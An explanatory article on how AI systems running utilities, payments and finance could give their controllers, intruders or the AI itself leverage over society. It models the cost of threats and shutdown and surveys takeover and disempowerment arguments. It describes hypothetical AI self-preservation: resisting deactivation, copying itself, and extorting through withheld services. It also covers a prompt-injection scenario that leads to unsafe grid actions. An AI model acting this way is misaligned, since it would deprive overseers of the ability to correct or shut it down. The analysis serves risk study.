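# How an AI System's Control of Utilities, Finance and Credit Could Become Leverage over Society

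## What critical infrastructure is and how software runs it

Critical infrastructure is the name governments give to services whose loss would quickly harm public safety or the economy. It includes electricity, water, telecommunications, payments and about a dozen others. Networked computers run most of these services from day to day, and operators have begun to hand parts of that work to artificial intelligence. Whoever runs an essential service may gain leverage over the people who depend on it, meaning the ability to obtain concessions or avoid removal because those people would otherwise lose the service. If an AI system runs the service, that leverage could belong to the company or state behind the system, to an intruder, or conceivably to the system itself. Nobody has documented an AI system using control of a public service to extract concessions. The concern is based on how these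 services work, what happened when other parties cut them off or threatened to, and experiments with AI models.

### Which services count

In the weeks after the September 11 attacks, Congress defined critical infrastructure as "systems and assets, whether physical or virtual, so vital to the ..." that their incapacity or destruction would have a debilitating effect on security, the national economy, or public health and safety. That wording is still law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026). The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which coordinates protection at the federal level, lists 16 sectors in its *Critical Infrastructure Sectors*: chemicals, commercial facilities, communications, critical manufacturing, dams, the defence industry, emergency services, energy, financial services, food and agriculture, government services,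 healthcare, information technology, nuclear sites, transport, and water and wastewater.

Deciding what counts as critical within a sector has proved harder than naming the sectors. According to the Congressional Research Service, the first national database of critical assets grew from 160 entries in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006, including petting zoos and water parks. Federal policy has since moved part of the way from protecting listed assets to keeping functions going, so any single power station or pipeline matters somewhat less. Focusing on functions also suits software better, because one program may serve hundreds of sites without being located at any of them. Private companies own much of this infrastructure, so they usually decide whether to install an AI system.

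The European Union defines critical infrastructure as what is needed to provide an essential service. Its 2022 directive on the resilience of critical entities covers eleven sectors: energy, transport, banking, financial market infrastructure (trading venues and clearing houses), health, drinking water, waste water, digital infrastructure, public administration, space, and the production and distribution of food. Credit scoring, the rating of borrowers by how likely they are to repay, has no entry of its own on either list.

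### One loop through a water utility

In a typical water system, a town's utility might keep a hilltop tank filled to between, say, three and five metres. A sensor in the tank measures the level and sends it as an electrical signal to a programmable logic controller, a small, rugged computer in the pumping station. The controller compares the reading with a stored limit and starts a pump when the level drops below three metres. It repeats this all day without human approval.

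The controller also sends its readings to a supervisory system, usually known as SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), which collects data from every tank and station in the town and displays it on an operator's screen. Suppose a main bursts, and the water level in the tank keeps falling even though the pump is at full power. The operator sees an alarm and clicks to start a second pump. The supervisory system sends the command to the controller, which closes a switch to start the pump, and some minutes later the sensor registers rising water.

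A power company's loop has the same parts, with circuit breakers in place of pumps, but much of it runs faster. When a line short-circuits, a protective relay has to open the breaker in a fraction of a second, before an operator could read the alarm.

Engineers use the term operational technology for the computers and controllers that operate physical equipment such as valves, breakers and pumps. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), issued with eight other US and foreign agencies, arranges this technology in levels. Sensors and motors are at the bottom, followed by local controllers, then supervisory systems for a process and for a whole site. At the top is the business network, where the company keeps its email and accounts. Control software, meaning the programs that monitor and direct a service, runs at most of these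 levels. The term does not include what the programs control, such as pumps and water, or money in finance.

Reading from the control loop and writing to it are separate permissions. A program that can only read may mislead the operator, but it cannot start a pump. Authority to act means permission to change something, rather than only read data or give advice. A program can have this authority without controlling the machinery directly. If it can change the stored water level at which the pump starts, it could lower that level from three metres to half a metre and leave the town with a nearly empty tank, even though every component worked as designed.

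### One card payment

When a shopper taps a card to buy groceries, the card's chip generates a one-time code. The terminal sends the code, card number and amount to the shop's bank or the bank's processing company, which forwards them to a card network such as Visa or Mastercard. The network identifies the issuing bank from the first digits of the card number and sends it the request. That bank's software checks the code, the balance or credit limit, and usually a fraud score, then sends back its approval or refusal. The whole process takes a second or two.

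If the issuing bank approves a card payment, at first it only reduces the amount the shopper has left to spend. Later, the shop sends in its final claim, the issuing bank debits the shopper's account, the shop's bank credits the shop's account, and the two banks settle between themselves.

If the water utility's software fails, the water is still in the tank, and a crew with the right key can open a valve, provided the utility still employs the crew. A bank balance has no physical equivalent, because it is a debt that the bank owes its customer and records in its ledger. If nobody can read or update the ledger or any copy of it, the vault holds nothing that staff could deliver to the customer instead. Banknotes would still be usable, but only by people who already hold them. In finance, therefore, the software record is the service itself, and anyone with authority to change the record has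 authority over the money.

### Fixed rules, forecasts and agents

The pump controller follows fixed rules written by an engineer, often in ladder logic, a programming style that looks like a wiring diagram. Another engineer can read the rules and predict what the controller will do at any water level. Automation of this kind has acted without human approval for decades, so machines making decisions in a power grid are a new concern only if they do something other than follow fixed rules.

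In machine learning, by contrast, engineers give a program years of records, such as weather, time of day and water use, and the program adjusts its internal numbers until its predictions fit those records. It then produces estimates, such as tomorrow's demand or the chance that a bearing will fail this month. It is hard to trace how the program reached an estimate, and its accuracy can fall when conditions move away from the training data, a problem that CISA and its partners list as model drift. A forecast affects equipment only when a person or a rule acts on it.

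An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out a series of actions without a person approving each step. Many agents choose their next action using a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text. An agent with the goal of cutting this week's pumping costs might look up electricity prices, fetch the demand forecast, rewrite the pump schedule, check the result and try again. Nobody writes that sequence beforehand, and it may differ between runs because developers usually build some randomness into language models.

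Mark Bailey, who teaches at the US National Intelligence University, describes the standard worry with a hypothetical in HSToday's *Critical Infrastructure and the AI Control Problem*. During a heat wave unlike any in its training data, a grid-balancing system calculates that cutting off a whole region is optimal. A badly written fixed rule could also black out a region, but an engineer has a fair chance of finding the error by reading the rule, and a much smaller chance of finding a bad correlation in a trained model.

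According to CISA, utilities currently tend to use predictive models at the operational levels near the equipment and language models in the business network, sometimes on data exported from the plant. CISA and other agencies advise that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for operational technology, but their guidance doesn't include a count of how many utilities follow this advice.

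### Four degrees of involvement

The type of AI system doesn't determine how much it is allowed to do. A language model can be limited to read-only access, while a forecasting model's output can control a motor directly.

In the most limited arrangement, an AI system only reads data. For example, a model checks supervisory readings for early signs of a failing pump and raises an alert. CISA and its partners prefer that utilities push copies of this data out of the control network, so that the model has no standing connection into the network.

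Some systems go further and recommend what to do. The usual case is predictive maintenance, where a program recommends taking a generator out of service before it breaks and the engineer can ignore the advice. In the guidance's worked example, which the agencies call fictional, the buyer wants a system that detects failures 30 days ahead and cuts downtime by 25%.

A system that acts with human approval prepares a change, such as new controller settings, and waits for someone to release it. The guidance calls for human checkpoints like this where AI is updating control logic. Their value depends on the person reviewing the change. In HSToday's *AI in Critical Infrastructure*, security analyst Anna Corsaro argues that operators grow so used to a tool's outputs that a recommendation engine becomes the de facto decision-maker, without anybody acknowledging the change. She offers no measured case,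 but the mechanism is familiar to anyone who has clicked "accept" out of habit. An approval step is weak evidence of safety until someone has checked how often the approvers refuse.

Finally, a system may act alone. According to CISA, some modern controllers run small, pre-trained models to balance loads or keep equipment in a known safe state. In the card payment described above, a machine-learning fraud score can lead the issuer to refuse the payment while the customer is still at the till, with no employee involved.

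The agencies' guidance gives types of use as examples but names no utility that has adopted them. An older case, from Google's data centres, shows more clearly how a named operator gave an AI system more authority over nearly the same task. In 2016 the system recommended cooling settings, which staff then put into effect. By 2018 Google had let it adjust the cooling directly, within safety limits that a local control system checked, and staff could take back manual control at any time.

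### What control means, and who could hold the leverage

"Control" is a confusing term in this subject because it has at least two meanings. In military usage, it is a kind of authority. A commander has control of a unit when the rules entitle the commander to give it orders. In the same sense, a water board has control of its pumps by law and of its suppliers' work by contract.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, preprint dated July 22, 2026) instead defines control by results, as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that would not come about anyway and to achieve them reliably. By this definition, a utility controls the water supply if it can decide on a pressure and reliably get it.

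They list four conditions for that. Somebody must be able to choose goals and revise them. There must be a working loop of sensing, decision-making and intervention, as in the earlier example of the tank, the operator and the pump. The parts of the organisation must pull in compatible directions. And the system needs enough capacity to deal with whatever disturbs it, a condition they take from the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby, who called it requisite variety. Raw power alone is not enough, since a heating system that measures the temperature once a year will not keep a room warm, however large the boiler.

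Suppose a utility's contract lets it switch off a supplier's AI system at any time, but the utility has since let go of the people who could run the pumps without it. The utility has full legal authority to order the shutdown, but it could not supply water afterward. Legal authority is the right to direct a service, control is the practical ability to do so, and leverage comes from control. Software permissions are separate from both, since an intruder with a stolen password has permission to act within the system but no legal authority to do so.

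Chin and colleagues' definition leaves "plausible" and "reliable" to the context, so two people could look at the same utility and disagree about whether it is in control. But the framework makes clear that people can lose control without an AI system gaining it. If a botched update stops every pump in town, the utility loses control and no one gains it. The town may learn from the outage how dependent it has become, but it has nobody to bargain with, because leverage requires someone or something that can restore the service or withhold it.

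One of the three candidates is the AI system itself. Chin and colleagues are willing to treat an AI system as setting goals if its behaviour is sufficiently goal-directed, even if it is not conscious. Experiments would be needed to find out whether any existing system would use a public service in this way.

The company or state that directs the system could also hold this leverage. That possibility doesn't depend on assumptions about the AI's motives, since firms and governments already bargain with what they control. Company and state control can overlap. CISA and its partners warn that suppliers based abroad may have to follow their own government's directions, even against the customer's interests.

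The last is an intruder who has taken over the system. The intruder might steal credentials, tamper with the data a model learns from, or use prompt injection, which means planting instructions in text that the system will read and may follow.

A household with dry taps would not know whether a company, an intruder or an AI system pursuing its own goals had cut off the water. Anyone trying to restore the service would need to know, because the remedies differ. A court can compel a company within its jurisdiction. Engineers can shut out an intruder by revoking credentials and restoring a clean copy of the software. If the cause were an AI system with valid permissions, the operator would have to withdraw those permissions and then run the pumps some other way.

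## How dependence turns into leverage

An AI system that runs a utility's pumps creates more leverage the longer crews would need to take over from it. If an operator could withdraw the system's permissions and have crews running the pumps by the next morning, nobody would gain much leverage, but a three-week delay would give a great deal to whoever controlled the system. Sociologists and political scientists described this kind of power long before utilities began buying AI, and their theories can be used to calculate it roughly.

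### Power as somebody else's dependence

Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, objected to calling a person or group "powerful" without saying over whom. The same person may dominate one neighbour and defer to another, so Emerson, an American sociologist, treated power as a property of a relationship. He defined A's power over B as the amount of resistance from B that A could potentially overcome, and he equated it with dependence:

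power of A over B = dependence of B on A

B's dependence on A rises with how much B wants something that A can provide or block, and falls with how easily B can get it elsewhere. Emerson also counted the difficulty of using the alternative, so a second supplier that needs a year to install its software hardly helps a town whose taps are dry today. He left the exact formula to be settled by experiment. In the experiments he reports, group members conformed more if they cared about the group and less if other groups accepted them. This is thin evidence for a claim about power grids, but the theory is still useful for knowing what to look for. A town can do little to reduce its need for water, so its dependence on an AI system varies mostly with the alternatives available.

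Under Emerson's definition, power exists before anyone uses it, but it becomes visible only when one party demands something the other would rather refuse. The absence of any recorded demand by an AI system therefore doesn't establish how much leverage the system or its supplier already has.

Dependence also runs both ways, since a supplier may need the town's fees. Emerson called the difference between the two sides' power the "power advantage". Even when their power is equal, each side still depends on the other and can hurt it badly.

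Emerson identified four ways for the weaker side to reduce the imbalance. It can want the thing less, find it elsewhere, make the stronger side value the relationship more, or deprive the stronger side of alternatives, usually by joining with others in the same position. A water utility might build more storage, keep a trained crew, become its supplier's showcase customer, or negotiate jointly with neighbouring towns. Emerson distinguished these from what he called cost reduction, in which the weaker side changes its values until giving in no longer hurts. A water board that comes to accept its supplier's yearly price rise as inevitable may feel better, but it is still just as dependent on the supplier.

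### Hubs that can cut off and watch

Emerson expected lopsided relationships to be unstable, because using power pushes the weaker side to look for a way out. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized Interdependence*, are much less hopeful that the weaker side can escape in large economic networks. New members tend to connect where many others already have, and a service with many users is often worth more to each of them. Traffic therefore concentrates in a few hubs. Leaving a hub makes sense only if many others leave at the same time, so somebody has to organise the move.

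The history of SWIFT, the cooperative through which banks send each other payment instructions, is a good test of Emerson's optimism. In the 1970s the New York bank that later became Citibank was developing its own messaging system, and rival banks in Europe and America worried about becoming dependent on it. They built SWIFT as an alternative, as Emerson would have predicted. SWIFT had roughly 500 member firms in 22 countries in 1977. By 2016 it had some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries, and the system that banks had built to avoid depending on a rival had created a larger dependence.

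Farrell and Newman identify two ways for a state to use a hub. It can deny others access or penalise them for using the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect, or it can read the information passing through, which they call the panopticon effect. The United States has done both with SWIFT, tracing terrorist funds after September 11 and, together with Europe, getting Iranian banks cut off in 2012, according to the national-security publication Lawfare.

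A state with a hub on its territory can't necessarily use it both to watch others and to cut them off, because it also needs laws and institutions that let it give the hub orders. Farrell and Newman conclude that Washington could monitor financial messaging and cut others off from it as long as its allies agreed. It could monitor the internet even without their agreement, but it had no domestic institutions for demanding that other countries be cut off.

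Software permissions affect how much leverage an AI company has over a utility. Suppose one company's model reads pump data at 500 water utilities but has no authority to act. If the company withdrew the model, the pumps would keep running. If the same model sets the pump schedules, withdrawing it may stop the water, at least until somebody writes a schedule by hand. Access to maintenance records would also help the company target any later threat, because it would know when each town last tested its manual controls and which tests failed.

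Farrell and Newman applied the idea of weaponized interdependence to states, but Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines it more broadly as a condition in which "an actor" can exploit its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage. That definition easily covers companies. Applying it to an AI system is a further step, because the system would have no legal jurisdiction and would have to rely entirely on its technical access.

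Farrell and Newman's theory excludes ordinary commodity trade, where there are many suppliers and no shared network. If a utility could replace its forecasting model as easily as it changes its chlorine supplier, no hub would form. They also argue against an older view, associated with the political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, that interdependence is mostly mutual and that states hesitate to damage networks they need themselves. Which view fits a particular service depends on how much each side would lose if it were disrupted.

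### What a threat could extract

As an illustration, suppose a city uses a steady 1,000 megawatts of electricity. Economists estimate the value of lost load, which is the cost to users of each unit of electricity they want but don't receive. If that value is $10,000 per megawatt-hour, a complete blackout costs the city $10 million an hour, or $720 million over 72 hours.

A fallback would let the city keep the service going without the system that normally runs it. If the fallback takes six hours to start and then serves 80% of the load, the first six hours still cost $60 million. For the other 66 hours, the city lacks only a fifth of its power, which costs $2 million an hour, or $132 million. The total loss is $192 million.

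Suppose that whoever controls the supply threatens to cause this blackout unless the city makes a concession. Let C be the city's loss if the threat is carried out and K the threatener's own loss, such as fees, equipment or a lawsuit. The concession, x, might be money, a longer contract or a permission, valued here in dollars. Compared with the blackout, a deal leaves the city better off by C − x and the threatener better off by x + K. The mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950 that bargainers would settle where the product of their two gains is largest. In this case that means equal gains:

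C − x = x + K, so x = (C − K)/2

C − K is close to what Emerson called the power advantage, expressed in money. With K at $100 million, the city concedes $310 million without a fallback and $46 million with one. The fallback cuts the city's loss by 73% but the concession by 85%, because K, the threatener's own loss, stays the same while the city's loss shrinks.

Starting the fallback sooner reduces the concession but cannot eliminate it if the fallback serves only 80% of the load. Even with an instant start, the loss would be $144 million and the concession $22 million. The concession disappears only if the loss, C, falls to K. To achieve that, a fallback that starts after six hours would need to serve about 94% of the load.

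The model has weaknesses. It assumes that the first hour of a blackout does as much damage as the sixtieth, although hospital generators may be running out of fuel by the sixtieth. It also assumes that both sides know C and K and can wait equally long for a deal. If the threatener is more patient and takes three-quarters of the joint gain, the concession without a fallback rises to $515 million. A government might also refuse on principle to pay anything. Under all these variations, better alternatives for the city reduce what a threat is worth, and that result matters more than the dollar figures.

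### Leverage without any threat

Suppose instead that nobody demands anything, but engineers notice that the AI system running the city's grid has been changing settings for no reason they can find. This might be a harmless fault or the start of something serious. Let p be the probability that leaving the system on leads to a serious harm, and H the size of that harm. Shutting the system down is sure to cause harm of size C, so on average it is worthwhile only if p × H is greater than C.

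For a harm of $50 billion, shutdown is justified when the probability of harm exceeds 1.44% without the fallback, or 0.38% with it. If engineers put the probability at 1%, the expected harm is $500 million. They therefore leave the suspect system running in the city without a fallback, where shutdown would cost $720 million, but switch it off in the city that has one. The evidence against the system is the same in both cities, and the system has done nothing to protect itself in either.

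The table shows these results and those for a slower fallback that takes a day to start. Both fallbacks serve 80% of the load.

| | No fallback | Fallback after 24 hours | Fallback after 6 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| City's loss over 72 hours (C) | $720 million | $336 million | $192 million |
| Concession to a threat (K = $100 million) | $310 million | $118 million | $46 million |
| Probability above which shutdown is worthwhile (H = $50 billion) | 1.44% | 0.67% | 0.38% |

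No engineer can tell a 0.4% chance of disaster from a 1.4% chance. Someone would have to decide whether to shut the system down with very poor information, and a wrong decision does less harm if a shutdown causes little disruption.

The calculation also assumes that shutdown prevents all the harm. If it prevents only half, perhaps because other machines have already acted on the system's outputs, the threshold without a fallback doubles to 2.88%. The decision-maker's incentives may distort the threshold much further. An operator that would have to pay for the whole outage but only a tenth of the larger harm has a threshold of 14.4%. A manager who orders a blackout will also have to justify it without proof that it prevented a disaster.

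Some people would also lose much more than the average from a shutdown. A smelter owner whose metal solidifies in the pots when the power fails, or a patient on a home ventilator, has a strong reason to fight a shutdown that would benefit the city as a whole. Before the city can switch anything off, it has to settle who decides and who compensates whom, and the suspect system stays on while people argue.

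### How AI researchers put the argument

The example so far assumes the city's dependence. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks suggests how such dependence could grow without anyone planning it. He argues that natural selection needs only variation, some resemblance between generations, and differences in how widely variants spread. AI systems could meet all three conditions, because developers build different systems, base new ones on old ones, and copy whatever sells.

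Hendrycks compares a system that is simple to deactivate with one that is tightly integrated into daily operations. Operators are more likely to remove the simple one. Over many rounds of replacement, the systems still running would tend to be those that were hard to remove, even if no developer wanted that and no system tried to bring it about. He adds that a system could also contribute to this outcome by arguing that easy deactivation makes it less reliable, or by getting operators to rely on it for basic needs. He calls such behaviour "selfish" but explains that the word describes effects and implies no conscious intent.

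This plausibly explains why software is hard to get rid of, and it would apply equally well to an old payroll program. It doesn't establish how strong the effect is, because buyers also influence which products spread. If utilities insist on products they can remove easily, those products will spread. One of Hendrycks's own examples counts against him on this point. Microsoft protected its Internet Explorer browser by requiring it for certain websites and stopping users from uninstalling it. This kept the browser in use for years longer, but people still moved to better ones, and Microsoft retired it in 2022.

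*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) warns that AIs could become embedded in society and expand their influence in ways people can't reverse. Its section on the subject draws heavily on Hendrycks's paper, so it is better read as a restatement than as separate evidence.

Dependence is only one of several properties that can make an AI system hard to switch off. A system might gain power faster than people can respond, or do harm that nobody notices in time. It might run in too many places for a single switch to stop it, copy itself onto new machines, or defend itself with anything from lawyers to weapons. These properties would defeat people who had already decided to act, whereas dependence gives people a good reason not to act in the first place. Dependence also requires less of the AI system. Even a simple grid-balancing program that can't plan or copy itself could be very disruptive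 to remove, and a more capable system that later replaced it would be protected in the same way.

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) lists fifteen developments that could leave governments unable to restrain advanced AI. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley research group that has long warned about the technology. One of the fifteen is societal dependence. As AI becomes part of the economy, the military and daily life, the visible downsides of restraining it grow, even if the risks of carrying on are larger. Barnett rates dependence as difficult to reverse, while he rates the release of a dangerous model as "almost impossible" to reverse. He also expects AI companies' political influence to make the dependence worse.

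Barnett, though, is writing about the development of new AI models. Under the arrangement he describes, governments would ban the largest training runs but let people keep using existing models that are not catastrophically dangerous. A city could keep the system that runs its grid while its government stopped companies from building a more powerful successor. Dependence on a deployed system is therefore a weaker obstacle to restraining development than it first appears, though it is a much stronger obstacle when the problem is the deployed system itself.

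Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe organisations in much the same position as the utility that could order a shutdown but had let its pump crews go. They add that this outcome is "not inevitable" and name independent fallbacks, retained human expertise and tested transition procedures as ways to make interruption less harmful. In the example, all of these lower C.

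Sienicki and Sienicki also point out that redundancy can make shutdown easier or harder. A backup that can carry the load without the suspect system makes it easier, but extra copies of the suspect system make it harder, even though an engineer might reasonably have installed them for reliability. Sienicki and Sienicki give no numbers for these effects, and they describe their formula for intervention capacity as an uncalibrated way of organising the factors. None of these writers measures how dependent any actual utility is.

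### Why an open threat is hard to use

If the city refuses to pay, carrying out the threat costs the threatener $100 million and gains it nothing, so a threatener interested only in this one bargain would back down. If the city expects that, it concedes nothing. The $310 million figure therefore depends on the city believing the threat.

A threatener can make its threats believable in several ways. If it deals with many cities, it may accept a loss in one to frighten the others. Ransomware gangs do the damage first and then sell the repair, so the victim doesn't have to guess whether they will act. Software can also carry out a threat automatically. For example, a program can be written to stop scheduling a city's pumps when the program's licence expires, and it will do so without any further decision unless the supplier renews the licence. Suppliers have used expiring licences for decades,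 mostly to get invoices paid.

But a threat that the city believes is also evidence that the system is dangerous. Engineers who had put the probability of serious harm at 1% would have to raise their estimate sharply after an extortion demand, probably well past the 1.44% at which shutdown becomes worthwhile even without a fallback. The city also has to consider that the system might demand more money after the first payment. Three payments of $310 million would total $930 million, more than the blackout would cost. If the city could run its grid without the system after those 72 hours, enduring the blackout and removing the system would be the better choice.

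A supplier that a city depends on has good reason never to make a threat. It can raise its price at renewal, decline an inspection or postpone an unwelcome software change, and each time the city will weigh the annoyance against the difficulty of leaving. Commercial lock-in already works this way. The leverage is also hard to detect from outside, because a city that keeps an AI system for fear of an outage behaves the same way as one that keeps it because it is satisfied.

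### Counter-leverage through electricity

AI systems also depend on people. They run on chips in data centres, which need electricity, cooling, network connections and someone to replace failed parts. An AI system that blacked out the region around its own data centre could end up switching itself off. This risk raises K in the formula. The threat would be worth nothing if the threatener stood to lose at least $720 million against the city without a fallback, or $192 million against the city with one. Keeping a fallback and keeping the ability to cut off the data centre therefore reinforce each other.

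Cutting the power to a data centre is physically simple. A crew can open a circuit breaker at a substation by hand, even if software normally does it. But data centres usually have batteries and diesel generators for outages, and the data centre may be in another country. Other customers also share the building. If it hosts a hospital's records and a bank's ledger, cutting the power could disrupt both, and the people operating the breaker, like the city, would have to weigh that harm before acting.

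The system may not need that particular building, either. Barnett notes that a frontier model might take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips to train but can then run on a single cluster of only a few. Controlling electricity is therefore a strong way to control the training of new models, which takes huge, conspicuous sites, and a weaker way to control a finished model, which can move. But a copy running on a rented server abroad can't control the city's water unless it can still reach the pumps. If the pumps can run without outside instructions, cutting the utility's external network link and revoking the system's credentials would often work better than trying to cut off the system's power.

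Counter-leverage also depends on who, if anyone, controls the system. A company could lose revenue or its operating licence, or be sued, so a city can put pressure on it without cutting its power. A foreign government may be indifferent to those losses but worry about retaliation. The threat of a power cut would deter an AI system acting on its own only if its behaviour were directed at staying in operation. Otherwise, the prospect of losing its data centre would add nothing to K, and the city would have to actually cut the power to stop the machines in that building.

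## How an AI system could come to hold control

An AI system could come to run a city's power grid without the city making any one decision to let it. Engineers may delegate one decision after another because the system makes them well. The city may also buy the same model as everyone else, let AI write the software that controls its circuit breakers, or fail to notice that an agent has permissions nobody meant to give it.

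### Operators delegate decisions

In delegation, an operator's own managers give an AI system authority to act, usually because it does the job better or more cheaply than staff. Duncan Sabien argues that this would be enough to put AI in charge of power grids and financial systems in *Takeover Not Required*, an essay published before September 2025 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Barnett's employer. He is writing about superintelligence, AI that far outstrips people at every intellectual task, and he thinks it would not need to seize control because people would hand it over "willingly and enthusiastically".

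His argument starts with the ordinary usefulness of AI. Google used AI to cut the energy needed to cool its servers by 40%, and people soon treat a gain like that as the baseline and plan around it. Companies connect whatever systems AI can improve to the best model they can afford. If a future model is powerful enough to be dangerous, it will probably also be the best at running these systems, and it will already be running many of them.

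Sabien illustrates the competitive pressure with two investment firms that use equally powerful AIs for day trading. One has a team that tries to understand every recommendation before acting on it, by asking the AI to explain itself, studying its code and running simulations. The other firm follows its AI blindly. Once such AIs reliably beat human traders, the second firm makes much more money, because it can execute hundreds or thousands more trades a day.

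Suppose an average trade earns $100, the careful firm can check 50 trades a day, and its rival makes 1,000 without checking them. Over 250 trading days, the careful firm earns $1.25 million before paying its analysts, and its rival earns $25 million. Now suppose that one recommendation in ten million would lose $2 billion, and that the analysts would catch it. The rival makes 250,000 trades a year, so it can expect this loss about once in 40 years. It will have earned only $1 billion by then, so on average it loses money. But it will look like the better business for decades, and the careful firm may close long before the loss shows that checking was worthwhile.

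If one trade in 10,000 were ruinous instead, the blind firm would probably learn its lesson within weeks. Competition is fairly good at punishing frequent mistakes but bad at punishing rare, enormous ones, especially when other people bear most of the loss, as they do in a blackout.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) likewise argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that companies in general could become uncompetitive if they keep strict human oversight. They add that companies stop investing in human skills once they expect AI to take over a task, so an operator may start losing its experts before it has installed any AI. This is a forecast about incentives, and the paper doesn't measure how strong those incentives are.

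The last step in Sabien's argument is that removing a better AI system causes a greater loss. Suppose a hospital adopts AI and goes from saving 100 lives a week to saving 200. Going back would mean 100 more deaths a week, even though the old way of working was acceptable a short time before. In the blackout example, this greater loss means a larger C. Sabien also doubts that people would agree to accept the loss in an emergency. When Thomas Edison died in 1931, the US government briefly considered cutting all electric power for two minutes as a tribute. Critics objected to the lost output and the danger to life, and President Hoover led a voluntary one-minute dimming of lights instead.

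A tribute is a weak test of what people would accept to avoid a disaster, as Sabien partly concedes. Californian utilities have deliberately cut power to hundreds of thousands of customers at a time to stop their lines from starting wildfires. Californians generally accept that wildfires are a real danger, but a government that wanted to switch off a suspect AI system would have to act while respectable experts still disputed whether it was dangerous.

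### Objections to the argument

AI also makes it cheaper to change suppliers, as Sabien himself acknowledges. A model can convert old data and rebuild the connections between programs, work that used to keep companies on outdated software for years. This should weaken any one supplier's leverage. It helps much less when a utility wants to stop using AI altogether, because switching models doesn't bring back the pump crews. A replacement also has to be safe on live equipment, and utilities have few opportunities to test it. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, August 2026), a review from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, lists short testing windows among the constraints that AI security researchers tend to overlook.

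Many organisations use several models, and Sabien accepts that this might last. Using several models protects an operator only if one can do another's job. A bank that uses one model for fraud detection and another for customer service depends on both and has no substitute for either.

A better reason for doubt is that trading firms are a poor guide to water utilities. Trading firms compete with each other, but a town's water utility is usually a monopoly, and residents can't switch to a rival that charges less because it checks less. Budgets and contractors' bids still create pressure to check less, but a careful utility doesn't go bankrupt as a careful trading firm might. Engineers who run dangerous equipment are also rightly cautious, because their equipment is old and has to keep running, and false alarms are expensive. Even so, Thapa and colleagues report that infrastructure organisations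 are adopting generative and agentic AI faster than methods for checking it are maturing. Caution can also keep installed systems in place, since an industry that takes years to approve a new controller may take just as long to approve its removal.

Regulators could change these incentives by requiring everyone to check. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) models the choice between delegating and verifying as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by skipping the checks whatever the others do, but all end up worse off than if everyone had checked. Hila argues that norms enforced by institutions can prevent this outcome. The model concerns people who use AI in their own work, but the remedy also applies to the two trading firms, because the careful firm is no longer at a disadvantage if both must check.

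Finding a check that works at the speed of an AI system is difficult. Burges Salmon, a law firm, describes a 2026 global survey of AI in finance whose organisers concluded that "traditional manual oversight" doesn't suit the technology. According to Family Wealth Report, a British review the same year recommended that the authorities monitor the move to autonomous models. It also recommended that supervisors adopt AI agents of their own, so regulators would be delegating work to AI too.

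Sabien's argument is therefore strongest in finance, where firms compete directly and make decisions quickly. For power and water, it gives a reason to expect gradual delegation, but it doesn't show that operators that keep their checks will disappear.

### How much operators have delegated so far

British finance has been surveyed repeatedly by its own regulators, which makes it a useful place to look. 

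The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed financial firms in 2019, 2022 and 2024, and published the latest results in the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024). By then 75% of firms were using AI, up from 58% two years earlier, according to Financial Reporter's *75% of financial services firms using AI*. Fifty-five percent of all AI uses involved some automated decision-making. Of those, 24% were semi-autonomous, meaning the model made a range of decisions alone but referred critical or ambiguous ones to a person.

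The Stack reported that only one use in 50 involved fully autonomous decisions. The firms rated the work of most models as having low materiality, for instance because it affected few customers. However, these figures count each use once, no matter how many decisions it involves, so a fraud model that refuses card payments for an entire bank counts the same as a program that sorts the post.

The figures are also two years old. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* mentions a new survey in progress. According to CIO Dive, the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit group, reported in June 2026 that 62% of financial firms had deployed AI agents and that 93% of those firms, or about 58% of all the firms, gave the agents autonomy. The 58% can't be compared directly with the Bank of England's 2%, because it is a share of firms rather than of uses, and "autonomy" could mean anything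 from filing a document to moving money. But it fits the industry-wide shift towards agents that the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) describes.

Telecoms companies grade their networks on a scale from TM Forum, an industry association. At level 0 staff do everything by hand, and at level 5 the network runs itself in all circumstances. At each level in between, software takes on more of the sensing, analysis and decisions. A grade may apply to only one task or one part of a network, so a company could have highly autonomous software saving power at its radio masts while engineers still change the core routing by hand. This makes it hard to judge from a company's overall level how much it depends on the software, unless the company also names the task.

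Delegation on electricity grids is harder to quantify, because neither CISA's guidance nor the review by Thapa and colleagues counts installations.

### When approval stops being control

An operator can keep the right to approve every action and still lose control of what happens. Thapa and colleagues describe a hypothetical grid company that buys an AI assistant to sort incidents, plan maintenance and advise the control room. The assistant searches engineering manuals, incident tickets and suppliers' notices, and an intruder alters one of them. Later, during a disturbance, the assistant recommends a switching action that is unsafe but looks procedurally correct, and a tired operator facing too many alarms accepts it. The action puts more stress on neighbouring systems, and other tools reuse the same wrong information.

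The assistant in this example has no authority to act. The operator clicks the button, but the intruder has in effect chosen the action.

Control can also pass to the AI system without an intruder. Operators may trust the system too readily, which psychologists call automation bias. Engineers may have given it an objective that omits something they care about, such as minimising cost without a requirement to keep a hospital supplied. Or it may have learned a goal that matched the engineers' intentions in training but doesn't in unfamiliar conditions. Thapa and colleagues consider speed the newest problem, because a system may finish acting before anyone can review its actions.

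One proposal is to measure the time from the start of unsafe behaviour to its containment. Staff have to detect the problem, confirm that the alarm is real, work out what it means, escalate it, get approval, act, and check that the action worked. If each of these seven steps takes two minutes, containment takes 14 minutes. An agent that changes one setting every ten seconds will have made 84 changes by then. Instant detection would reduce this only to 72, while limiting the agent to one change a minute would reduce it to 14.

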